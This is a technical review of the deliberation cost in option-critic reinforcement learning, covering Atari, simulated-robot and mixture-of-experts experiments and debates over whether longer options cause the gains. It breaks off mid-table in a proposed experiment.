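Harb and colleagues built the cost into asynchronous advantage option-critic (A2OC), an adaptation of A3C. A3C is an actor-critic method in which several copies of an agent play at the same time and send their updates to one shared network. Consecutive frames of a game are very similar, which can make training a deep network unstable, and copies in different parts of the game provide more varied data. The earlier Atari version of option-critic got this variety by replaying stored experience, which fits poorly with a method meant to learn from its newest steps.

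The network receives the last four frames as small greyscale images. For each option it produces a value, a termination probability and a probability for every action. The selector needs no output of its own, because it picks the option with the highest value nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random. Harb and colleagues usually ran 16 copies, each of which repeats these steps:

1. The selector picks an option if none is running. The option policy picks an action, which the agent repeats for four frames.
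2. The agent observes the reward and the new screen, and stops the option with probability β. If the option stops, the selector picks again. In the version with λ = γ, the agent also subtracts η from the reward.
3. The copy continues until the episode ends, until an option stops after a minimum number of steps, or until it reaches a maximum number of steps. The shorter paper sets the minimum at 5 and the maximum at 30.
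4. The copy works backwards through these steps. It starts from V in the last state and calculates a return G for each step by adding the reward to γ times the return that follows.
5. It moves the option's value towards G, makes the action more likely if G is higher than that value, and updates β using A + η. It then sends these changes to the shared network.

Longer options also change how the critic learns, because the stretch in step 3 varies in length. The critic's targets contain about five steps of real reward followed by an estimate when options stop quickly, but can contain up to thirty steps when options last longer. Raising η can therefore affect the agent's score for reasons unrelated to deliberation.

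Anyone who reimplements the algorithm should check the sign in step 2. Harb and colleagues' pseudocode adds the cost to the reward, and Bacon's thesis writes the new reward as the old one plus η, although the text of both works describes a subtraction. With a positive η, the printed formula would reward the agent for stopping. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* subtracts the cost from the reward, as the derivation requires.

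### Choosing the size of the charge

η is measured in units of return, so the same value can be negligible in one task and overwhelming in another. In the two-option example, η = 0.5 was enough to make the agent keep the worse option. If every reward were ten times as large, the options would be worth 100 and 96, the worse one's advantage would be −3.8, and the agent would learn to leave it even with η = 0.5. If every reward were a tenth as large, η = 0.05 would be enough to make the agent keep it.

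Harb and colleagues tried deliberation costs (η) from 0 to 0.03 in their Atari games. Higher costs made the options stop less often, though the size of the effect varied by game. They say the effect depends on the ratio of η to the state values, so a game with many high rewards needs a larger cost. The differences in value between options are probably a better guide to how large the cost should be, since only the advantage enters the update. In a game where every option is worth about 1,000 but no two differ by more than 0.01, a cost of 0.02 would keep the agent from stopping any of them.

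*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* reports the same difficulty with simulated robots. It divides all rewards by 10 to make training more stable, which also makes a given η ten times as large relative to the rewards. Performance did not improve in proportion to η. The paper attributes this to differences in the scale of returns between tasks and during training, and suggests that agents should learn η themselves. Mann and colleagues had made their main penalty proportional to the largest possible reward per step. This adjusts the penalty when rewards are rescaled, but the largest reward may be a poor measure of how much the options differ.

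The right deliberation cost, η, also changes during training. In their shorter paper, Harb and colleagues found that a high η from the beginning made options last for entire episodes. In their view, value estimates are random at first, so the option that happens to have the highest value gets longer before the agent has learned what the others are worth. They therefore raised η steadily from zero over the first half of training and then held it constant.

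The size of the charge an agent needs depends on its selector. The shorter paper also tried a selector that learns a probability for each option instead of picking the best one almost every time. If such a selector picks the options worth 10 and 9.6 equally often, V is 9.8 and the better option has an advantage of +0.2 without any charge. The paper describes a charge as less necessary for these agents. Their termination rates always fell to low levels very early in training, which the paper suggests kept them from learning different options.

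Too large a deliberation cost can keep options from stopping too early but leave the agent using too few of them. Bacon trained agents in a four-rooms task where reaching the goal was worth 1. Without a deliberation cost, their options stopped almost immediately. Setting the cost, η, between 0.01 and 0.015 made the options last longer, but with large values the selector also tended to use fewer of them, because the running option gave up control less often.

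## What did the penalty gain in experiments?

Researchers have tried deliberation costs in Atari games, on simulated robots and inside a language model. Penalizing termination could make options last longer, increase the agent's reward, or reduce the resources used for switching. But an agent's options may last ten times as long without it playing any better, and choosing options less often may save very little computation, as with A2OC.

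### Longer options

Harb and colleagues trained A2OC on four Atari games (Amidar, Asterix, Breakout and Hero) for up to 80 million frames. They used the same learning rate in every experiment and varied the penalty, η, from 0 to 0.03 in steps of 0.005. With no penalty (η = 0), the average termination probability rose to 100% very quickly. Increasing η lowered it.

In Amidar, the player moves along a grid of paths and tries to cover as much of it as possible without running into enemies. Harb and colleagues drew the agent's route over the screen, with a different colour for each option. The colours changed constantly for the agent trained without the penalty, while each colour covered a long, unbroken stretch of path for the agent trained with it. The researchers say that the second agent was continuing the option along these stretches, not stopping it and picking it again. Another picture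 shows that its options ended at intersections, where it could pick an option that led in another direction.

The margin η that the penalty adds to the option advantage A probably explains this. Along a straight path, the agent can only go on or turn back. If the running option is going the right way, choosing again gains almost nothing, so A is close to zero and even a small η makes A + η positive. At an intersection, the options lead to different places, and one of them may lead towards an enemy. If staying with the current option is worth 0.3 less than choosing again, an η of 0.02 leaves A + η at −0.28, so β rises. The penalty therefore removes only the terminations that make little difference to the return.

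The most persuasive evidence that the penalty gives options a sensible length is a picture of a route in one game, Amidar, which Harb and colleagues picked because its grid makes the options easy to inspect. They don't count how many terminations fell at intersections and how many fell elsewhere, and a game without corridors may have no such obvious places to end an option.

In their shorter paper, Harb and colleagues trained agents on Alien, Asterix, Breakout and Chopper Command, with a deliberation cost that rose gradually to 0.01 or 0.025. The options collapsed early in training, when the cost was still close to zero, and their termination rates started at 100%. The rates then fell, and the higher cost had much more effect. So a deliberation cost can reverse a collapse as well as prevent one. The reversal wasn't guaranteed, because updates are very small when the termination probability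 β is near 1.

Later work treats the charge as a standard part of the method. *On the Role of Weight Sharing During Deep Option Learning* (2019) says that, since the first paper, option-critic systems have needed η to avoid learning to always terminate. But in the four rooms, Harutyunyan and colleagues found that A2OC agents tended to collapse even with a deliberation cost.

### Higher scores in Atari

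Harb and colleagues also report the final scores of their agents:

| Charge | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| λ = 0, η = 0.010 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| λ = 0, η = 0.020 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| λ = 0, η = 0.030 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| λ = γ, η = 0.005 | 323 | 3,200 | 407 | 0 |
| λ = γ, η = 0.010 | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
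| λ = γ, η = 0.015 | 650 | 3,500 | 416 | 14,275 |
| λ = γ, η = 0.020 | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |
| λ = γ, η = 0.025 | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |
| λ = γ, η = 0.030 | 567 | 2,450 | 392 | 19,745 |

With λ = 0 and η = 0.02, the agent scored 9% higher than the agent without a charge in Breakout, 72% higher in Amidar, almost three times as high in Asterix, and more than seven times as high in Hero. At η = 0.03, the scores in all four games were lower than at η = 0.02, and the Breakout score was below that of the agent without a charge. The theory predicts a peak between the extremes.

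The results with λ = γ are much less consistent. This setting produced the best Asterix score in the table, 8,700, but also a Breakout score of 182, less than half the agent's score without a charge, and a Hero score of 0. The Hero score came with the smallest charge in the table, so options that ran too long are an unlikely explanation.

Each entry in the table is a single figure without an error bar, so it is hard to separate the effect of the charge from luck. With λ = γ, the Amidar score went from 650 to 285 to 777 as η rose from 0.015 to 0.02 to 0.025. Such small changes in η are unlikely to have large effects in opposite directions, so two agents trained with the same charge could probably differ by several hundred points. The gain from 512 to 880 in Amidar may therefore be luck, and the gain of 35 points in Breakout is even easier to doubt.

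The improvement in Hero is too large to dismiss in this way, because eight of the nine charged settings scored above 13,000. But the score of 2,625 without a charge is also a single result, and the ninth charged setting scored zero, so an agent can fail in Hero even with a charge. If two of the ten settings failed at random, there would be a one in five chance that the setting without a charge was among them. A few more runs without a charge would show whether its low score was due to chance.

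The four games together give somewhat better evidence. With λ = 0, agents trained with the penalty beat the agent trained without it in 11 of 12 comparisons. With λ = γ, they did so in 16 of 24. These comparisons aren't independent, since all nine within a game use the same no-penalty score, and a score that was low by chance could skew them all. With λ = 0, η = 0.02 gave the best score of the three penalty sizes in every game, a pattern that doesn't depend on the no-penalty score. If the size of the penalty made no difference, the same size would come first in all four games only about 1 time in 27.

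The simpler setting, λ = 0, also did better overall. It scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons at the three charges that Harb and colleagues list for both settings, even though it makes the agent less far-sighted. One possible reason is that λ = γ makes the prediction problem harder. Another is that the table reports only the game score, and an agent with λ = γ may give up some of that score to avoid charges.

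### Compared with agents that have no options

Harb and colleagues list published scores for two methods without options, A3C and the older deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a value for each action and picks the action with the highest value.

| Agent | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 739.5 | 6,012 | 401 | 19,950 |
| A3C | 283.9 | 6,723 | 551.6 | 28,765.8 |
| A2OC without a charge | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
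| A2OC with λ = 0, η = 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |

Without the penalty, A2OC scored below DQN in all four games. With it, A2OC scored above DQN in three, though only slightly in Breakout and Hero. It beat A3C, the method it builds on, only in Amidar. The comparison with A3C is rough because A3C's scores come from games that began at positions taken from human play, while A2OC started from random positions.

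Much of the gain from the penalty therefore made up for performance that option-critic had lost. In Hero, the collapsed agent scored less than a tenth as much as A3C. This is surprising because, in theory, options lasting one step shouldn't reduce the return. One possible reason is that an agent with several options has several policies to train. If it changes option at every step, each policy learns from scattered moments of play, and the agent may need more experience to perform as well. The theoretical proof doesn't rule out this slower learning, because it concerns only the best achievable return. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, since it didn't include A3C trained under the same conditions.

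### When the scores rose

The shorter paper gives more detail about timing, describing how score and termination rate changed together during training. Its agents trained for 80 million actions, or 320 million frames, four times as many frames as in the longer paper. In Alien, the agent with a penalty of 0.025 developed longer options and scored better, and its score rose as its termination rate dropped.

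In Asterix, a charge of 0.025 lengthened the options early in training and slowed learning. With a charge of 0.01, options stayed short until halfway through training. They then began to lengthen, and the agent immediately started to outperform the others. This fits Harb and colleagues' reason for raising the charge gradually. But the charge also reached its full size at the halfway point, so option length wasn't the only thing changing.

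The two papers report different results for Asterix. A penalty of 0.025 that was also included in the critic gave the best score for this game in the longer paper but slowed learning in the shorter one. The gradual increase and the longer training may explain the difference, but it may also be due to chance.

If scores rise as options lengthen, the longer options didn't necessarily cause the improvement, because the critic's targets in A2OC also change with option length.

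### Simulated robots

The same four researchers tested the deliberation cost on tasks with continuous actions in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*. Atari has a small set of discrete actions, but in these tasks the agent chooses how hard to push each joint of a simulated body, which can be any number within a range. Most of the tasks, which ran in the physics simulator MuJoCo, reward the agent for moving the body fast in one direction. The agent observes the joint angles, joint speeds and position of the body's centre of mass.

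Proximal policy option-critic combines option-critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which alternates between collecting experience and updating the policy several times on that experience. PPO removes the incentive to move the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one beyond set limits, so one batch of data can't change the policy too much. The combined method applies the deliberation cost with λ = γ. Its selector learns a probability for each option, so it should need the deliberation cost less than an agent that nearly always picks the best option.

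The researchers compared agents that had two options each with PPO agents that had none. They ran 12 random seeds for one million steps. They used PPO's published settings without searching for better ones, and they divided the size of each training batch by the number of options so that agents with options wouldn't train on more samples. These choices make the comparison fairer and better replicated than the one in Atari.

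Agents with options and a deliberation cost learned faster and scored higher on most of the tasks. One example run, on a two-legged robot called Walker2d, uses a deliberation cost of η = 0.1. With rewards divided by 10, the agent loses the equivalent of one point of the original reward each time it terminates an option.

The clearest gain came in HopperIceBlock, a task the researchers had modified themselves. A one-legged robot has to get past solid, slippery blocks by jumping over them or sliding across the top. An agent that scores below about 1,200 points hasn't learned to pass a block and continue, and only the agent with options scored above that level. It used one option to hop along open ground and both options to get over a block.

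In the standard tasks, the agent used one option to gain momentum at the start of the episode, then ran a single other option for the rest of it, much like the dominant-option failure. Its options lasted a long time and it outscored PPO, but choosing well among options can't have contributed much after the first few moments. The researchers say that the benefits of a hierarchy show only in an environment that suits it, such as the one with the ice blocks.

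The comparison also doesn't show how much the charge contributed, because the agent with a deliberation cost also had two options, while the other agent had none. The uneven relation between η and performance doesn't help to separate the effect of the charge from that of the options. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026), a fixed charge of 0.02 led to a 92.56% success rate over the first 250 episodes of Pinball, where an agent steers a ball around obstacles. Two variable charges led to higher success rates.

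### A system in which switching is expensive

None of these agents saved much by choosing less often. In a large language model, changing the active part of the network can take a lot of time. Zeyu Shen and Peter Henderson applied the deliberation cost to this problem in *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*. Layers in a mixture-of-experts model contain many alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Computation per token depends only on the experts the router picks, so developers can add many more experts without slowing the model down.

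This works as long as all the experts fit in the graphics processor's memory. If they don't, the system has to fetch an expert from slower memory whenever the router selects one that isn't loaded, and each fetch delays the output. Current models would need to do this constantly. Shen and Henderson recorded which experts three open models used on prompts that included chat, code and mathematics. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a layer changed its active experts on about 95% of tokens. In the other two models, which have more experts to choose from, the figure was 98% to 100%.

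gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 32 experts each, and the router uses four experts per token. Shen and Henderson defined an option as a set of 16 or 8 experts that a layer may use. While the option runs, only those experts have to be in fast memory, and the router picks its four from among them. Each layer has a small controller that works as follows:

1. It reads the layer's current representation of the text and the set of experts now allowed.
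2. It computes β and stops the option with that probability.
3. If the option stops, it samples a new set of experts.
4. The model produces the next token using the allowed experts.

The primitive actions are tokens, and the option policy is the language model restricted to the allowed experts. In this system, terminating an option almost always means switching to a different one. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 experts out of 32, so the controller is unlikely to sample the same set again.

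The reward measures how closely the altered model follows the original. For each token, it is the logarithm of the probability the original model gives that token, minus the logarithm of the probability the altered model gives it. Its average is highest, at zero, when both models give every token the same probability. A model could exploit this reward by producing repetitive text, for which the two models' probabilities easily match. Shen and Henderson therefore sampled tokens from a mixture of one fifth the original model and four fifths the altered one.

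Training adjusted the controllers, the routers and small additions to the model's other weights. The penalty affected only the update of β, as with λ = 0 in Atari. This reward doesn't train the altered model to outperform the original, so the experiment couldn't show a gain like the one Harb and colleagues reported in Atari scores. It could show only how much accuracy the model loses when it switches less.

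### The price in accuracy

Shen and Henderson tested the models on competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and general knowledge in several languages (MMMLU). Each cell in the table shows the percentage of correct answers, followed by the percentage of tokens on which a layer changed its set of experts.

| Experts allowed | Test | Original model | η = 0.02 | η = 0.03 | η = 0.04 |
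|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | MATH | 71.5 / 58.6 | 64.0 / 4.1 | 58.5 / 1.3 | 55.0 / 1.2 |
| 16 | MMLU | 79.5 / 57.1 | 72.5 / 4.2 | 67.5 / 1.3 | 63.0 / 1.2 |
| 16 | MMMLU | 67.5 / 54.5 | 59.5 / 4.2 | 56.5 / 1.4 | 49.5 / 1.2 |
| 8 | MATH | 71.5 / 79.0 | 27.5 / 9.2 | 23.0 / 7.4 | 15.5 / 5.4 |
| 8 | MMLU | 79.5 / 77.4 | 48.5 / 8.5 | 41.0 / 7.6 | 38.0 / 5.0 |
| 8 | MMMLU | 67.5 / 75.5 | 39.0 / 9.0 | 31.5 / 8.0 | 22.5 / 5.4 |

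The original model has no allowed sets, so Shen and Henderson defined its switching rate by assuming that a layer keeps the router's 16 highest-scoring experts loaded until the router selects one outside that set, then loads the new top 16. On MATH, such a set would last less than two tokens on average. With a controller, the allowed sets lasted about 24 tokens at η = 0.02 and about 83 at η = 0.04.

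With 16 experts and the lowest penalty, the model kept about nine tenths of its accuracy while switching about a fourteenth as often. Higher penalties reduced switching less for each point of accuracy lost. For example, raising η from 0.03 to 0.04 hardly reduced switching, which was already close to 1%, but lowered accuracy by another 3.5 to 7 points. With 8 experts, the model lost more than half of its accuracy on MATH even at the lowest penalty. Most of that loss probably comes from the small number of experts, since these models switched more often than the ones with 16.

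Each test had only 200 questions, so the margin of error for most of the trained models is 6 to 7 points either way, and the results for neighbouring charges overlap. But accuracy fell with every increase in η, on all three tests and with both set sizes, so a real trade-off is likely. A bigger weakness is that Shen and Henderson trained only one model per setting, so the whole table comes from six training runs. They make no claim about which settings train more reliably.

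It also isn't clear how much of the drop in switching comes from the charge. The controllers started with β at about 0.05, so they already switched far less often than the original model. No run used η = 0, which would have shown whether switching climbs back towards 100% without a charge, as it did in Atari. Comparing runs with different charges gives better evidence, since all the controllers started from the same β. During training, β also came to vary more within a response, so the controllers were learning to switch at some tokens and not at others.

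For comparison, Shen and Henderson pruned the original model to a fixed set of 16 experts per layer, so that it never switched and needed no loading. One version kept the experts the router used most often, and another kept those that best reproduced the layer's output. The better version scored 53.5% on MATH, 55.5% on MMLU and 48.0% on MMMLU. The controller with η = 0.02 beat these scores by 10 to 17 points. With η = 0.04, its lead shrank to 1.5 points on MATH and MMMLU and 7.5 on MMLU, so a model trained with a high penalty for switching may do little better than one that can't switch.

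Even the larger lead may not come from switching alone, because the models with controllers had extra training to imitate the original and the pruned models did not. Shen and Henderson note that giving a pruned model the same training would separate the two effects, but they leave that test to future work.

### From fewer switches to lower expense

Shen and Henderson estimate that keeping 16 experts per layer would reduce the memory needed for gpt-oss-20b by 37%, or about 4.7 GiB, and that keeping 8 would reduce it by 55%. They didn't build a system that loads and unloads experts, so it is unknown whether the model would run fast enough. As in the Atari experiments, they chose the value of η rather than basing it on a measured loading time.

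A low switching rate per layer can still mean frequent interruptions, because each layer switches on its own schedule. At 4.1% per layer, the 24 layers make a total of about one switch per token. If they switched independently, at least one layer would have to load new experts on 63% of tokens. At 1.2%, the figure would be 25%. In the original model, about 14 layers would switch on every token, so total loading could fall a great deal, but the output might still pause often. Shen and Henderson say the most straightforward way to save memory would be for all layers to switch at the same time. They kept the layers separate because a joint choice for all 24 would have far more possible options and be much harder to learn.

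The switching rate also counts every change equally, whether a new set replaces one expert or all 16, but loading time depends on how many experts are new. A penalty based on the measured time for each change would let the controller prefer fast switches to slow ones, and would give η its originally intended computational meaning.

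## Is longer persistence the cause of the gains?

The Atari agents with a deliberation cost kept their options for longer, and most of them scored higher. The longer options may not be the reason, because the cost η also changes how an agent explores. The selector can pick an option at random only when the previous one stops. Suppose one in ten of its picks is random. If every option lasts one step, the agent follows a random pick for one step about once every ten steps. If every option lasts ten steps, it follows a random pick for ten steps in a row about once every hundred. Both agents spend a tenth of their time on random picks, but the second gets much further from its usual route.

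In A2OC, η also changes the critic's targets, and when λ = γ, it changes the values themselves. Comparing agents with different numbers of options raises a similar problem. Liu and Jing point out in *When Do Options Help?* that an agent with more options also has more policies to train, and its selector must choose among more options.

The 1999 proof showed that leaving an option whenever Q is below V never hurts. An agent with λ = 0 and a positive η sometimes stays when Q is below V, so the deliberation cost can't raise its return once its options have settled and its values are accurate. Any gain has to come from what the agent learns during training, or from protection against errors in its estimates.

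### When learned termination adds nothing

Liu and Jing analyse termination functions learned from return alone, without a deliberation cost. They replace the gradual update of β with the rule it approaches, which continues an option if Q is above V and stops it otherwise. If the selector is greedy and the stopping test uses the same estimates, Q can never be above V, so the rule stops every option at every step, and the agent behaves exactly like one with β fixed at 1.

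The rule stops even the best option, because a tie between Q and V also triggers a stop. This makes little difference to behaviour, since the selector would pick the best option again. But the result depends on β having reached its final value. During training, β for a worse option may still be well below 1, so the agent will sometimes stay with that option.

The equivalence no longer holds with a deliberation cost, because the agent then continues any option worth more than V − η, including some that the selector would not pick. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an effect from the deliberation cost.

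### When learned termination blocks exploration

The situation changes if the selector explores and the stopping test doesn't account for this. Liu and Jing study a selector that adds a bonus to each option's estimated value. The bonus is larger for options whose actions the agent has rarely tried, a standard way to keep it from dismissing them too early. The stopping test uses the estimates without the bonus.

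Their example has one state and two options. The good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while the bad option always gives 1/2. Each option has two actions with the same reward distribution. The agent tries each of the four actions once, starting with the good option's two. With probability 1/16, both of those give 0, so the agent estimates the good option's value at 0. It is then running the bad option, which it correctly values at 1/2. The good option's bonus eventually grows large enough that the selector would choose it, but the stopping test compares the estimated values, 1/2 and 0, so the bad option continues. The agent never tries the good option again, so it never corrects the estimate.

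The loss from this mistake is 1/4 per step. Over T steps, the learned rule's expected loss compared with always running the good option is at least (T − 2)/64. For an agent that stops at every step, the expected loss is at most about 64 ln T + 2, because the selector can act on its bonus. After a million steps, the expected loss is at least 15,600 for the learned rule and at most 890 for the agent that always stops. The lower bound exceeds the upper bound only after about 44,000 steps, so the bounds don't show which agent does better in a short run.

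The 1999 proof still holds, but it assumes exact values and a fixed selector. In this example, the agent estimates values from a few tries, and its selector changes as it learns.

Blocking exploration can also help. If the good option always gives a reward of 1, the bad one always gives 0, and the agent is already running the good one, the learned rule keeps it there. That agent loses 2 in total, all from the initial tries, while an agent that stops at every step keeps going back to the bad option. Liu and Jing therefore claim only that learned termination has no general guarantee. Their selector also explores differently from option-critic's, which picks at random, so the theorem doesn't show how often option-critic gets stuck in this way.

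A deliberation cost would probably strengthen the blocking, because the good option's estimate would have to exceed the bad one's by more than η before the agent switched to it.

### Stopping at every step

Liu and Jing tested the theory in the four rooms by comparing agents whose β was fixed at 1 with ordinary option-critic agents. Their five tabular versions of the task differ in how often the agent slips to a neighbouring cell or jumps to a random one. In two further versions, Direct and Inertia, neural networks control an agent that moves continuously through the same floor plan. Each action moves the agent by about one unit in Direct and changes its speed in Inertia.

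The table shows the percentage of extra steps the agents with learned termination needed, averaged over the last 100 of 1,000 training episodes. A negative number means learned termination did better.

| Version | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, no disturbance | −23.8 | +0.7 | +11.1 |
| Tabular, slips with probability 1/3 | −11.6 | −0.9 | +29.9 |
| Tabular, slips with probability 1/2 | −18.8 | +4.8 | +37.0 |
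| Tabular, jumps with probability 1/3 | −20.0 | +1.8 | +29.9 |
| Tabular, jumps with probability 1/2 | −14.6 | +5.0 | +20.6 |
| Neural, Direct | +5.3 | +0.3 | −29.0 |
| Neural, Inertia | −1.0 | +0.2 | +16.4 |

In the tabular versions, learned termination took 11.6% to 23.8% fewer steps with two options and 11.1% to 37.0% more with eight. In Liu and Jing's explanation, a selector with more options has more exploring to do, so blocking it does more harm. The neural results have no consistent direction, and with eight options their margins of error are wide enough to allow a large effect either way.

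These figures come from agents that were still exploring, so they reflect both what the agents had learned and how randomly they were acting. Liu and Jing avoided this in a second comparison, where each move subtracts 1 from the reward. They froze the trained agents and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal exactly. Agents with learned termination needed 962, 821, 377 and 117 steps with one, two, four and eight options. Agents that stopped at every step needed 963, 822, 384 and 122. The differences between the two kinds of agent are within the margin of error, so agents improve with more options even when no option lasts longer than a step. But the second comparison changed both the reward and the evaluation method, so it doesn't explain why learned termination did better with two options in the first comparison and constant stopping did better with eight.

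Liu and Jing's control removes the duration of options, but it also changes exploration, because it lets the selector pick at random on every step. Liu and Jing say that it removes only the duration.

The control may also have shortened the options only slightly. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, the options of ordinary option-critic agents in the four rooms lasted 1.46 steps on average after 5,000 episodes. If the options in Liu and Jing's agents were about as short, the experiment compared options of one step with options of one or two, and it provides little evidence about the much longer options that a deliberation cost can produce.

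### Policy necrosis

As an alternative to duration, Liu and Jing trace the benefit of more options to a fault in the option policies, which they call policy necrosis. An option is necrotic in a state if its policy has settled on an action that no optimal policy would take there.

The fault comes from two settings in the original option-critic agents. The option policy divides its preference for each action by a "temperature" of 0.001 before converting the preferences into probabilities. The learning rate is 0.25, so an update multiplies an action's advantage by 250 before it affects the probabilities. If four actions start out equally likely and the agent tries one that seems better than average by 0.008, a single update raises its probability from 25% to 71%. If the action seems better by 0.032, the probability goes above 99.9%. The agent then almost never tries the other three, and further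 updates barely change the policy in that state. Since the critic has learned very little at this stage, the choice of action is close to arbitrary.

Liu and Jing could count the necrotic states because the grid is small enough to solve exactly. In the version with a cost per move and jumps with probability 1/2, a typical option was necrotic in about 59% of states, whether the agent had one option or eight. But different options were necrotic in different states, so the share of states where every option was necrotic fell from 59% with one option to 36.5% with two, 15.5% with four and 3.9% with eight. If necrosis had been independent across options, the share with eight would have been 1.5%.

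Extra options therefore work as backups. If an agent's only option keeps walking into a wall, the agent is stuck. With eight options it can probably get away by switching to another, provided its selector picks one that works. In 43% of states, the eight-option agent's selector preferred a necrotic option even though a usable one was available.

Backup options help only if the agent can switch to them, so persistence could make necrosis more harmful. An agent with a high deliberation cost η might keep running an option that leaves it stuck against a wall, even when another option would free it.

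### Repairing the option policies

To test whether necrosis was the cause, Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes and then copied each one exactly, including the state of its random number generator. One copy continued as before. The other took a random action 10% of the time, which gave its option policies a chance to discover better actions. After another 500 episodes, Liu and Jing tested both without random actions, although the selector still picked a random option 10% of the time. The table gives the expected number of steps to the goal, averaged over the five tabular versions with a reward only at the goal.

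| Options | Continued as before | With random actions in training | Pairs in which random actions helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 350 of 350 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 344 of 350 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 211 of 350 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 138 of 350 |

Agents trained with one option and random actions did about as well as agents trained with eight options and no random actions. Ten episodes after the split, the repaired agents with one option needed only 156 steps. Stopping changes nothing when there is only one option, so how long options last can't explain this improvement. After the repair, extra options made performance slightly worse, probably because the agent had to divide the same experience among more policies.

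This is strong evidence about the original tabular agents, because the copies in each of the 350 matched pairs differed in only one way. It's less clear how much it explains about Atari. Harb and colleagues trained all their A2OC agents with a small bonus for keeping option policies random, which counteracts necrosis. In Liu and Jing's neural experiments, a similar bonus reduced the steps needed with one option from 977 to 207 in Direct and from 970 to 156 in Inertia. Necrosis may therefore have been milder in A2OC, and it can't by itself explain why agents with a deliberation cost outscored those without one, since both had the bonus.

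Liu and Jing didn't test deliberation costs. They call these costs stopgaps, because the costs hold β down without removing the reason it rises, but they leave open whether such costs can be shown to help. Their exact count of necrotic states also requires a task small enough to solve completely, so in a larger task researchers would need another way to judge which actions are acceptable.

*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* tests η directly in the four rooms, with ten runs per setting. A cost of 0.01 lengthened options from 1.46 to 2.33 steps, but the path to the goal went from 26.6 to 30.2 steps, a difference that could easily be chance with so few runs. A different kind of cost, which depends on how long an option has lasted, produced options of 27 steps and paths of 69. Longer options did not shorten the paths in either case.

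### How hierarchy helps simulated robots

The case for exploration is stronger in harder tasks. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk through a maze or push blocks. Agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress. The best agents had a high-level policy that set a new target position every 10 steps and a low-level policy that moved the robot towards it.

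Nachum and colleagues separated two uses of that interval: how long the agent kept a target while collecting experience, and how many steps of experience the high-level policy learned from at a time. For learning, all intervals longer than one step worked about equally well. For collecting experience, longer intervals tended to help in three of the four tasks and made no difference in the maze. But agents that set a new target on every step still made progress, so persistence alone didn't explain the advantage of the hierarchy.

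Next, they trained an agent without a hierarchy on experience that was 70% its own and 30% from the hierarchical agent. It performed about as well as the hierarchical agent in every task except the maze, where it did slightly worse. To do this, it needed both the hierarchical agent's experience and targets containing several steps of real reward. The hierarchy had mostly helped by finding useful experience.

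The clearest test of persistence used five ordinary agents, all trained on the task reward. One of them, picked at random, controlled the robot for a fixed number of steps before the next random pick, so neither selection nor stopping was learned. This matched the hierarchical agents in three of the four tasks, and it usually did much better when each agent kept control for several steps than when control could change on every step. Persistence helped here by improving exploration.

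A deliberation cost can lengthen both exploration and the stretches of reward that A2OC learns from, the two factors Nachum and colleagues found important. It could therefore raise scores even if staying with an option had no other benefit. However, Nachum and colleagues used fixed intervals, with five runs per setting, so their results don't show whether learning when to stop adds anything.

Persistence can improve exploration even when an agent has only one policy. In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) had agents repeat each random action for a random number of steps, and this alone improved exploration in a large set of tasks.

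### Other attempts to separate the causes

*Data-efficient Hindsight Off-policy Option Learning* (Wulfmeier, Rao and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that persistence helps with more than exploration. It compares agents with a single policy, agents that chose among several policies at every step, and agents that could continue an option. In simulated block stacking from camera images, agents that chose among several policies did better than those with one, and agents that could continue an option did better still. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that deciding whether to stop is easier to learn than choosing among all the options at every step. However, the agents collected their own experience, so exploration could explain part of the difference.

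Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried limiting the number of switches, which is closer to what a deliberation cost does. The limit had only a minor effect when agents learned their options from scratch, but it helped considerably when they already had trained options and had to learn a new, harder task. The researchers think that learning good options while also staying with each one for longer may be harder than just solving the task. If so, a deliberation cost might be more useful after the options have been trained, although A2OC applies it while the agent is still learning them.

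Some recent methods benefit from options without carrying them out in full. *OptionZero* (2025) plans ahead in Atari games with options of up to three actions. In one test, the agent used options only for planning and chose again after every action. It scored 1,008% on average, on a scale where 100% is human performance, about 85 percentage points above an agent without options. This agent beat the full version in Gopher, which requires precise moves, but did no better than the agent without options in Seaquest, where skipping unimportant frames helps.

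Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026), in *Three Steps at a Time*, trained agents to predict several actions at once. With three actions, average performance rose by 31.7% on robot-manipulation tasks with recorded data, and success rates rose by 93.1% on tasks where the agents collected their own data. To separate the effects of training from those of persistence, they also let the agents choose again after every action. They conclude that part of the gain comes from better training of the critic, because a sequence of actions gives the critic more information about the agent's goal than a single action does.

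Other work attributes better exploration to persistence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025), a robot arm that committed to several actions in a row paused less and reached more varied positions early in training. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) argues for a further benefit. Its agent with longer behaviours built on its early successes, while the comparison agents sometimes succeeded early in training but failed to build on those successes. None of these experiments varied the deliberation cost η.

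### How to isolate the effect of η

A test of the deliberation cost would have to keep exploration the same while changing how long the agent stays with its other choices. Three versions of A2OC could do this:

| Agent | Deliberation cost | Ordinary picks | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | last as long as β allows | last as long as β allows |
| B | η = 0.02 | last as long as β allows | last as long as β allows |
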